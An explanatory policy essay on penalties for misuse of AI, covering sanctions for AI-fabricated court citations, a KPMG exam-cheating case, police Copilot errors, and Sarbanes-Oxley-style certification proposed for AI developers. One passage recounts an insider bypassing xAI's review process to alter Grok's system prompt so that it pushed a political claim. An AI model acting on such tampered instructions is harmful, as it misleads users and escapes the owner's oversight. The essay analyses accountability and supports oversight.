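Judges have wide discretion over the amount of a sanction. Rule 11 limits it to what is enough to deter the lawyer, or others in her position, from doing the same again, so judges must estimate how much that is. Some Oregon judges start from $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge there imposed $15,500 for 15 invented cases and false quotations from eight real ones. In *Doiban*, a state appeal, the same rates gave at least $16,500, but the court ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000, partly because he had explained himself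 and adopted new procedures.

Lawyers who mislead the court usually fare worse. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 after she left her use of AI out of her first answer, and told her it would probably have been more lenient if she had taken responsibility. One of the immigration lawyers told the Ninth Circuit three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded it was possible. That court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months. Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from the whole district after finding that he had destroyed evidence of his AI use.

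Honesty usually reduces the penalty but seldom eliminates it. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case as evidence that a firm can avoid sanctions by being forthright with the judge. But the drafter in the Walmart case was removed from the case despite his candor. The Sixth Circuit credited a court-appointed defense lawyer with a prompt and candid response, but still refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

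Some lawyers have admitted AI errors only after someone else found them. Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, discovered before a hearing that ChatGPT had given him bad citations, but he did not tell the court. When the judge raised concerns, he blamed an intern, then admitted the truth six days later. He served a 90-day suspension. A published policy of lighter penalties for lawyers who report their own errors before anyone notices might have given him a reason to speak up.

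### From $5,000 to $110,204

The penalties have grown since *Mata*, and judges have added sanctions that cost a lawyer more than money.

| Case | Court and date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | New York, June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *People v. Crabill* | Colorado, November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Alabama, July 2025 | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar for three lawyers |
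| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees and double costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 across two lawyers |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from the court for two lawyers |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | Mississippi, June 2026 | Two lawyers fined and barred from the district for two years, two others fined $1,000 each and removed from the case |

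*Couvrette* was the largest American penalty in Charlotin's data as of October 12, 2026. About 86% of it, $94,704, was the other side's legal fees, so the total reflects the work the fakes caused more than how badly the lawyers behaved. In Canada, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports a costs order that an expert called the country's highest.

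Awarding fees gives opponents a financial reason to look for fakes. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. The judge had already ended the case against his side. Ending a case this way mainly punishes the client, who did not write the brief. The client in *Couvrette* likewise lost the right to bring the same claims again.

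Typical penalties are much smaller. Vaquill (2026) analyzed the 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than $1, and the median payment was $3,000. Professional discipline appeared in 116 entries. Some of the remaining cases were warnings, and others were orders to explain that the judge had not yet ruled on, so the share of lawyers who eventually pay may turn out to be higher.

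### The lawyer or the firm

When a firm has taken precautions, judges sometimes punish only the lawyer, much as Arlen and Kraakman would recommend. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the brief said about the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm, giving it credit for its precautions even though they had not stopped him.

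When a lawyer and a firm share the blame, the firm can pay more than the lawyer. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline, and lawyers at a second firm built it into a brief without checking it. The two firms had to pay $31,100, and no individual paid anything. A court in Cook County, Illinois, ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. A federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm but fined nobody, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

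Stanford CIS, a technology-law center at Stanford University, examined 114 cases involving American lawyers and found that they came overwhelmingly from solo practitioners and small firms. A lawyer who works alone has no employer to train her, monitor her or pay her fine, so the distinction between personal and employer responsibility often doesn't apply in practice.

### Whether more cases mean that sanctions failed

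Several judges have concluded that the early penalties were too light. The Alabama judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough to deter lawyers. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Vaquill's counts seem to support them. American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

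But the number of cases depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often they file fake citations, and how often somebody notices. Suppose 10,000 lawyers draft briefs with AI one year, 1% of them file a fake citation, and opponents notice a fifth of the fakes. Courts see 20 cases. The next year 40,000 lawyers use AI, fines make them more careful so only 0.5% file a fake citation, and opponents notice half. Courts now see 100 cases, five times as many, even though the average lawyer using AI is half as likely to offend.

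Real lawyers have moved in the same direction, although nobody knows by how much. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are students working at law firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has improved too. Since 2024, Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, has offered software that checks every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations. Charlotin has also built a checker. Judges and opponents who have read about *Mata* also know what to look for.

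Part of the rise may come from Charlotin finding older decisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. The quarterly figures he later published for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 of his 2,334 decisions for earlier years. He therefore seems to have added some 230 older decisions after 2025 ended.

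The share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fake is unknown. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, reports one documented case of hallucination for every 41,000 American lawsuits filed since the start of 2023. That ratio is only a rough substitute because it leaves out the fakes that nobody caught and includes millions of lawsuits in which nobody used AI. The rate among briefs that lawyers drafted with AI must be higher, perhaps many times higher.

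The trend has now reversed, but the decline is weak evidence that sanctions work. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers are filing fewer fake citations mainly because their software invents fewer cases, not because they fear fines.

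Some errors have also become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. A lookup tool will confirm that a case exists, but someone has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. A fall in invented cases could therefore hide a rise in misdescribed ones.

The penalties look weak even without the evidence from the counts. Suppose a lawyer saves $900 worth of her time by not reading the cases in a brief that AI drafted. If one such brief in twenty contains a fake citation and opponents notice half of the fakes, her chance of being caught is 2.5%. At the median penalty of $3,000, her expected sanction is $75. The fine alone would have to exceed $36,000 to make checking worthwhile, and few lawyers have paid that much.

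This calculation leaves out other losses, which can be larger than the fine. In April 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina reprimanded a government lawyer over fabricated quotations but did not fine him, citing the professional consequences he had already suffered. The calculation also assumes that checking is expensive. If software can confirm in ten minutes that every case exists, at a cost of $50, an expected sanction of $75 is enough to make her run it. Reading the cases still costs $900, so the same sanction is not enough to make her read them.

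Individual cases are only weak evidence of whether fines work. The lead lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell* and his firm paid $3,000 in July 2025 for a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, and in May 2026 the same judge fined them another $5,000 for a new citation error. This shows that a fine can fail to prevent another error, but not how often, because lawyers who pay once and then check every citation go unreported.

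A court could run a citation checker on a random sample of filings every quarter. It could then estimate the rate of fake citations, including those nobody had noticed, and see whether the rate fell after a severe order.

### An auditor's exam

Outside the courts, punishment usually depends on whether the employer has a rule against the misuse and catches it. The insurer that dismissed Ms Wu for uploading an audit table had no such rule and lost the case. KPMG Australia, one of the country's largest accounting firms, had both a rule and a way to enforce it.

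A KPMG partner in Australia uploaded training materials to an AI platform to help answer a question in an internal test about AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that the partner had to pay A$10,000 and retake the test. HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* explains that the partner, a registered company auditor, would forfeit the money from future income. The firm had caught 28 people using AI in internal tests since July 2025.

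KPMG found the AI cheating with monitoring tools it introduced in 2024, after widespread cheating on internal tests between 2016 and 2020. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the firm also plans to report AI cheating separately in its annual results. The American audit regulator fined the firm $450,000 in 2021 for the earlier cheating and ordered it to fix the problem, according to Ho's *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*.

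Arlen and Kraakman's theory would predict this order of events: a regulator penalizes the firm, the firm watches its staff more closely, and staff who break the rules are punished personally. But three years passed between the fine and the new tools, and other pressures may have contributed. As with court decisions, the 28 cases do not show whether cheating has become more or less common, because KPMG began to look harder at about the time that AI made cheating easier.

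A$10,000 is probably small beside a partner's annual income. The embarrassment may have been a heavier penalty, although KPMG did not name the partner.

### Two police cases

An English police force took an investigating officer off frontline duty after the officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a personal statement for a grievous bodily harm prosecution, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. The officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, in order to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place, but the judges wrote that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

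In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a local safety committee an intelligence briefing on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the committee relied on it when banning them from a match in Birmingham. The briefing mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly told Parliament that his force had not used AI. He later admitted in a letter to MPs that the reference to that match came from Copilot, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports.

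The home secretary told MPs that she had lost confidence in him. She had no power to dismiss him, but Fox, a lecturer in police studies, writes that he retired. His successor suspended the force's use of Copilot and announced tailored training, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, began investigating in January 2026. By late August the IOPC (2026) had notified Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it was examining their conduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefing, that a senior officer failed to ensure the document was accurate, and that Guildford may not have given it enough scrutiny. The IOPC sees an indication of gross misconduct in these three cases but had made no findings by then. Much of the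 investigation concerns whether the briefing treated Maccabi fans fairly, which has little to do with AI.

Investigators in this case looked beyond the person who typed the search and went up the chain of command, as an organization should want if it hopes to deter managers as well as staff. The outcome so far is less encouraging. Guildford left before any disciplinary finding, and the pressure on him grew sharply after he had to correct his denials. The force itself responded by withdrawing the tool, which prevents another Copilot error but does not make anyone check a briefing that draws on other sources.

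### The unauthorized edit to Grok

Some offences inside AI companies do not involve misusing AI. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room, and the company dismissed him, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. Ordinary eavesdropping law covers that allegation, as it would at a bank. A later section covers OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers the same year, which is a separate matter.

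A clearer case of misuse occurred at Elon Musk's company xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Gizmodo reported xAI's announcement that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The person responsible had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

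xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. The remedies it announced were procedural. It promised checks that would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The company may have disciplined someone privately, which could have deterred colleagues who heard about it. It gave employees at other labs no reason to expect a penalty.

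For this kind of misuse, a procedural fix is probably worth more than a penalty. A penalty works only on employees who weigh the consequences, while requiring a second person to approve every change also works on those who are angry, careless or certain that nobody will catch them. Publishing the prompts also helps with detection, since outsiders can compare Grok's instructions with its behavior. However, outsiders had to take xAI's word that the edit was unauthorized, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

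In July 2025 Grok posted toxic content again and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from its instructions. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, thought the company's changes had apparently encouraged the posts. A review that stops a lone employee from editing the prompt does not stop a bad instruction that the reviewers approve. If they approved this one, management was at fault, and disciplining the engineer who typed it would have punished the wrong person.

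## Executives who certify: the Sarbanes-Oxley model

Certification is one way to hold managers accountable for a bad decision. A named officer signs a statement that a report is accurate and that the company's controls work, and faces penalties if the statement is false. The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after a series of accounting frauds.

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Jeffrey Skilling, its former chief executive, told a House committee that he had known of no accounting practices meant to hide its debts. In *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, Engebretson and Meier (2011) doubt that a chief executive could know so little about his own company. But prosecutors had to prove what he knew, and a jury did not convict him until 2006. WorldCom, a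 telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. Asare, Cunningham and Wright write in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that Congress wanted to restore the investor confidence lost through these business and audit failures.

In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to the accuracy of their accounts, most of them by August 14. An officer who could not do so had to explain why, also under oath (Hirtle, 2003, *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on July 30 and extended certification to all listed companies.

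### What the officers sign

Under Section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief each certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission, and that the figures fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the checks that catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment. They certify that they have evaluated those controls within the past 90 days and reported their conclusions, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by employees who play a key part in the controls.

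The words "as far as they know" protect an officer whose subordinates deceived him, but the duties concerning controls make it hard for him to deliberately remain ignorant. An interview in the UC Davis Business Law Journal, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, explains that an officer who signs in good faith while being deceived is not liable. An officer with no idea what his managers are doing cannot sign in good faith. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* reports a similar allegation from a 2004 SEC complaint, that a chief executive signed both the filing and the certification without reading either.

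Section 404 supports the officers' statement about controls by requiring management to publish an annual assessment of the company's controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. This was expensive, and by 2007 the SEC had voted to drop one of the two opinions it had required from auditors, according to Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*.

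Under Section 304, if a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and finance chief forfeit the bonuses and share-sale profits they received in the 12 months after the original filing, according to PolicyRisk. A chief executive who received a $2 million bonus and made $3 million from selling shares in that period would owe the company $5 million. The section does not explicitly require the misconduct to be the officer's own.

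Section 906, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, adds a second, shorter certificate. In it, the officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who signs knowing that this is untrue faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. For an officer who does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

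Both offences require the officer to know that the report is wrong, so carelessness is not enough. If an insurer's sales division books $30 million of next quarter's premiums early, a finance chief who signs a report that includes them commits neither offence without knowing that the report is wrong. The statute does not define "willfully", which in criminal law usually means that the person also knew that the conduct was unlawful.

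| What the finance chief knew | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the division forged its records and she had tested the controls properly | No penalty under sections 302 or 906, though she may have to return pay under section 304 |
| Nothing, because she never asked how the division recorded its sales | A civil action by the SEC under section 302 |
| That the premiums were in the wrong quarter, though she thought the signature was a formality | Up to $1 million and 10 years |
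| That the premiums were in the wrong quarter, and that signing was a crime | Up to $5 million and 20 years |

The last two rows would be hard to tell apart at trial, because few finance chiefs could persuade a jury that they thought the signature meant nothing.

### Signatures further down the hierarchy

No chief executive can check every entry in a large company's books. Many therefore have subordinates certify their own parts of the report first. The Act does not require this practice, called sub-certification, but it spread quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) describes a survey of 555 corporate finance officials, more than two-thirds of whom already had to certify the information they supplied.

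Companies now routinely collect sub-certifications, which are signed by employees below the chief executive and finance chief. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports on a survey of 102 companies that the accounting firm conducted with the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, in late 2025. In the survey, 92% of companies collected signatures from employees every quarter, and 25% collected more than 50. The signers are usually senior. Some 71% of companies ask top executives other than the chief executive and finance chief to sign, and 66% ask senior vice presidents, but only 9% regularly ask managers.

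The forms can bring useful information to senior executives, because named people closer to the facts than the chief executive answer dated questions. About half the companies ask about undisclosed problems with suppliers, customers or partners, and 58% ask about events since the end of the quarter. One respondent told EY that formal concerns were infrequent but that the forms could prompt conversations and changes to the draft report. Investigators can also see later who vouched for which figure.

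But many companies said that the forms had rarely or never turned up a concern. Their accounts may be sound, though several of the survey's findings suggest that the forms may be a poor way of finding problems. The most common question, which 85% of companies include, asks signers to confirm that they have complied with the controls in their own area, so managers who have broken a rule would have to report themselves. About a third of companies have no formal process for looking into a concern, and 44% run the forms separately from the committee that reviews the report.

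The signatures may even discourage reporting. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a superior who had committed fraud had also signed a sub-certification denying it. Those participants felt less responsible for reporting the fraud, and were less willing to report it, than participants whose superior had signed nothing. Whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its report made no difference. The case was hypothetical, but the result is plausible, because a junior accountant may reasonably think that whoever signed is responsible for the matter. Section 806 of the Act protects employees who report fraud, but it does not remove that feeling.

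FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns of a similar problem at the top, where responsibility may shift to someone else or become unclear. A chief executive with 50 clean forms on file has good evidence that he signed in good faith. The forms protect him even if they are false, so he gains little by asking harder questions.

### How often anyone enforces it

The SEC seldom acts on a false certification alone. *Unflexed Muscle* (Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) counts fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 that alleged a breach of the rule that implements section 302. By comparison, the SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 combined. Most of the certification cases involved small companies, and the SEC usually added the certification claim to a fraud charge. The Steinbergs found one case in more than 20 years that rested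 only on a knowing false certification, and none that rested only on a careless one.

At each company, two officers each certify four reports a year under section 302, which makes eight certifications. If 4,000 companies file, that is 160,000 certifications in five years, and the SEC challenged the signers in fewer than 24 cases. Most of the certifications were presumably true, so an officer who signs a false one is more likely to be challenged than these figures suggest, but by how much is unknown because nobody knows how many were false.

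Criminal cases are rare too. In 2007 the federal Corporate Fraud Task Force reported on its first five years. Plourd noted that it had convicted 1,236 people, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs, but that only three finance chiefs had been convicted of direct violations of the Act. The count excludes some of the best-known cases, including those of the finance chiefs of Enron and WorldCom, which another team handled.

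The trial of Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, shows why prosecutors may not find section 906 very useful. Several of the company's financial executives had pleaded guilty, and he seemed an ideal first target, but in 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reports that false certification was one of three dozen charges and that the verdict form was 37 pages long. Lawyers told the paper that the verdict revealed little about the certification law itself. One of them, Timothy Hoeffner, said that if the jury had found that Scrushy knew of the fraud, a conviction for false certification would have followed.

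To convict an officer under section 906, a prosecutor must prove that the officer knew the accounts were wrong, and a prosecutor who can prove that can usually prove fraud. Another section of the same Act set a maximum sentence of 25 years for securities fraud, five more than for a willful false certification. By 2007, prosecutors had used that section in more than 50 of the task force's cases.

Section 302 could add more, because the SEC can use it against officers who were merely careless and whom fraud laws would not reach. The Steinbergs call these cases "low hanging fruit" and think the SEC has deliberately left them alone. The long sentences in section 906 do little to make up for this lack of enforcement. An officer who puts his chance of conviction at 1% faces an expected sentence of 73 days, even at the 20-year maximum.

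Few prosecutions could also mean that few officers lie. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

### Whether the signatures changed anything

The SEC's order of June 2002 gave economists a natural experiment. An event study compares a company's share price on the day of some news with the price predicted from the wider market's movement, and treats the difference as investors' reaction. If investors thought a sworn signature made accounts more believable, the shares of companies that certified should have risen.

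In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem ran this test on the 688 companies that faced the August deadline and found no significant market reaction, whether or not a company certified. More than 95% certified on time, and the others were in bankruptcy or already had well-publicized accounting trouble. Haslem told Yeager that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad."

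Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, reached the opposite conclusion. On average, the shares of companies whose officers certified by the deadline rose more than market movements would predict. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices also narrowed, a sign that outsiders felt less at a disadvantage. The gains were larger for companies under investigation, for clients of Arthur Andersen and for companies that counted their revenue aggressively.

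Hirtle's study of 40 bank holding companies, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value, helps reconcile the two. She found gains in market value of 0.85% to 1%, or $170 million to $200 million for a bank worth $20 billion. Only the banks that signed at least five days before the deadline had significant gains on the day they certified, perhaps because the first few signatures reassured investors about the other banks. Over the following year, analysts also disagreed less about the banks' future earnings. Certification probably raises a company's value mainly when investors have doubts about it, which would make the average effect across all companies small and hard to detect.

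These studies do not settle whether certification deters fraud. Congress passed the Act two weeks before the deadline, so share prices may have responded to the new law as well as to the signatures. Prices in August 2002 also reflect what investors believed then, not how executives behaved in later years.

People who work with the accounts mostly think the certification requirement made executives more careful. The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* cites a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors thought certification had improved the integrity of financial reporting. *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010) reports interviews with 30 audit managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms. They also thought certification had helped, but some of the other changes seemed more form than substance. Many said management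 still had a large influence on which auditor a company hired or dismissed.

Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, interviewed 22 experienced directors. The directors thought that certification had made people at every level of financial reporting take more ownership and care, but that it had also brought heavy costs. Some added that the Act as a whole had made audit committees and auditors more concerned with formal procedure, to protect themselves against lawsuits. Engebretson and Meier surveyed five professions and found that accounting teachers were the most hopeful about certification. Bankers, who rely on company accounts when lending, had little confidence that it would improve those accounts.

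Auditors and directors saw the changes firsthand, but auditors also earn more when the law requires more checking, and directors may want to believe their own boards improved. Engebretson and Meier would have preferred to compare the number of false accounts before and after the law, but could not, because companies conceal false accounts, which can go unnoticed for years. On this evidence, certification probably made many executives ask more questions. Whether it reduced fraud is unknown, and some scholars think the cost was too high. Romano, a law professor at Yale, called the Act's corporate governance provisions a policy blunder and argued that Congress should make them optional.

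### From accounts to aircraft and AI

The law professor Cary Coglianese and Sierra Blazer, then a law student, proposed in The Regulatory Review in 2019 that the chief executives of aircraft makers should certify the safety of their planes, as they certify their companies' accounts. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Under federal rules, only lower-level engineers and managers at Boeing had taken part in certifying the plane. They could face criminal charges for false reports, but prosecuting them would not change the incentives of the people who set the budget and the schedule. The company would pay any damages, and only after an accident.

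Coglianese and Blazer expected critics to object that a chief executive cannot understand hundreds of technical tests. They replied that he cannot know every bookkeeping entry either, and that his job is to choose capable people, oversee the controls and set the tone. Boeing's chief executive at the time had two degrees in aerospace subjects. They answer the objection about expertise well, but their claim that certification has prevented fraud goes further than the evidence they cite, the survey of auditors and a similar one of directors. Both surveys support the claim that certification increases diligence, which may be enough for their case, since they mainly want the chief executive to pay attention.

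California came close to applying the idea to AI. State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and take precautions against catastrophe. According to the California Legislature's summary of an early draft, developers would also have sent a new state agency an annual certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

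Perjury generally means stating something important that one knows to be false. An officer who certified in good faith and turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. But the draft asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, and experts can honestly disagree about whether a developer has that assurance. An officer might have feared that, after a disaster, a prosecutor would accuse him of lying when he had only been too optimistic.

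In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to remove the criminal penalties and the word "perjury", which it considered inessential to the bill. It objected more broadly that the bill let the state enforce safety standards before any harm had happened, while researchers were still working out the best practices. It accepted enforcement against companies that failed to publish or follow a safety protocol, or that made materially false statements about one.

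Wiener amended SB 1047 on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the certifications became "statements of compliance" to the attorney general, and that "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Existing law against giving false documents to a public agency would still have applied. Wiener said in his announcement that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying to the government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

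The change of standard from assurance to care probably mattered more to an honest officer than the removal of the perjury penalty. A signer can check whether the company took care, but he can only hope that a judgment about a future catastrophe is right.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint from February 2026, argues that AI developers resemble companies before 2002 because they know far more than outsiders do, profit from favorable reports, and publish claims about capability and safety that nobody independently verifies, with no personal liability for misrepresentation. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It would also require companies to disclose features that make a chatbot seem human and forbid them from shifting responsibility to an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

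### Where the comparison breaks down

Sarbanes-Oxley certification rests on several conditions, and AI developers meet some of them better than others.

When a finance chief certifies that a company's figures are fair, agreed accounting rules determine, for example, in which quarter a sale belongs. Accountants argue about difficult cases, but they agree that a sale to a nonexistent customer does not count. AI safety has no comparable rules. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 letter that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Companies have had more practice since, but an executive certifying AI safety would still be doing so mainly against rules that their own company wrote.

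Outside auditors also check the accounts, and the Act created a regulator to inspect the auditors. That regulator fined KPMG Australia in 2021 over cheating on internal tests. AI has no equivalent, so the preprint sensibly proposes independent audits and an oversight body. The auditors would still need a standard to audit against. If the developer chose and paid them, it would also have a large say in whether they kept the work, a problem the auditors interviewed in 2010 described.

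False financial statements tend to come to light. A company that reports $50 million it does not have will eventually fail to pay a bill and have to restate its accounts, which can trigger the forfeiture of executive pay under section 304. A claim that an AI model cannot help anyone make a weapon might be false for years without visible consequences. Harm can also follow from a claim that was reasonable when the officer made it. Without an equivalent of the restatement, it is hard to know when to take back an executive's bonus.

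Officers certify a financial quarter after it has ended, but a safety claim covers what a model will do next month, when millions of people will have tried new things with it and the company may have changed it. Somebody at xAI rewrote Grok's standing instructions in the middle of the night. If an executive had certified the model the day before, the certificate would have been out of date by morning.

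The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley holds up best on what an executive can know. He can ask which tests the company ran, who saw the results and what they recommended, much as he asks about sales figures, and he can find answers in logs. Knowing enough to certify is harder when AI does the work. *When AI Writes the Number* (Sampath, 2026) describes how companies now let AI models propose accounting entries that a finance chief must later vouch for, although a model cannot explain its judgment as an accountant can. In a case from Sampath's consulting work, an automated system approved supplier payments that met all its rules, but the underlying data were wrong, and the client overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. Only 3% of the companies in EY's survey ask on their sub-certification forms whether anyone used AI to prepare the information.

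Together these differences favor certifying what the company did over certifying what its model will do.

### A certificate an AI executive could sign

Take the company that launched a medical chatbot before a third of its safety tests had run. Its chief executive could not honestly certify that the chatbot was safe, and neither could the chief executive of a more careful company. Both could sign something like this before a launch:

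1. I have read the attached safety report on this model.
2. So far as I know, the report contains no important false statement and omits nothing that would make it misleading.
3. Before this release the company ran every test that its published safety policy requires, except those listed in Annex A. The report gives all the results, including failures.
4. I am responsible for the procedures that bring test results and safety concerns to me. I have checked within the past 90 days that they work, and Annex B sets out what I found.
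5. I have told the board and the outside evaluator about every serious weakness in those procedures that I know of, and about every attempt I know of to hide or alter a result.
6. This certificate is not a prediction of how the model will behave in use.

Some of these words expose the signer to penalties and others protect him.

| Words | Whom they expose | Whom they protect |
|---|---|---|
| "every test … except those listed" | An executive who leaves Annex A blank although he knows that tests are missing | One who lists the missing tests |
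| "So far as I know" | One who had read the safety team's warning | One whose staff forged the results |
| "important" | One who leaves out a failure that would have changed the board's decision | One whose report has a trivial error |
| "I have checked within the past 90 days" | One who signs without asking anyone | One who checked properly and missed something |
| "I have told the board" | One who kept a known weakness to himself | One who passed it on, even if the board did nothing |
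| "not a prediction" | Nobody | One whose well-tested model does harm anyway |

The third statement matters most, because an investigator could test it by comparing Annex A with the company's logs. Nobody would need to prove that the chatbot had hurt a patient or that the launch was unreasonable. The chief executive could still launch early, but he might well prefer to wait two months, because he would have to sign a list of the missing tests, and hospitals and regulators could read it before any patient used the product.

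If the head of product had wrongly told the certifying executive that every test was complete, he would be safe as long as his procedures were reasonable, but she would be exposed if she had signed a sub-certification. To avoid the weaknesses reported in EY's survey, the company should also collect a form from the engineers who ran the tests. The form should ask what they found, not whether they followed the rules, and it should go to both the head of product and the outside evaluator.

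The penalties could follow the Act, with a civil fine for executives who certify carelessly and prison only for those who knowingly certify something false. The Steinbergs' findings suggest that the fine would matter more than prison, if a regulator actually imposed it. Lawyers would argue most over the word "important", as they do over "material" in securities cases. A legislature could reduce these disputes by listing facts that always count as important, such as a failed test or a safety team's written objection to the launch.

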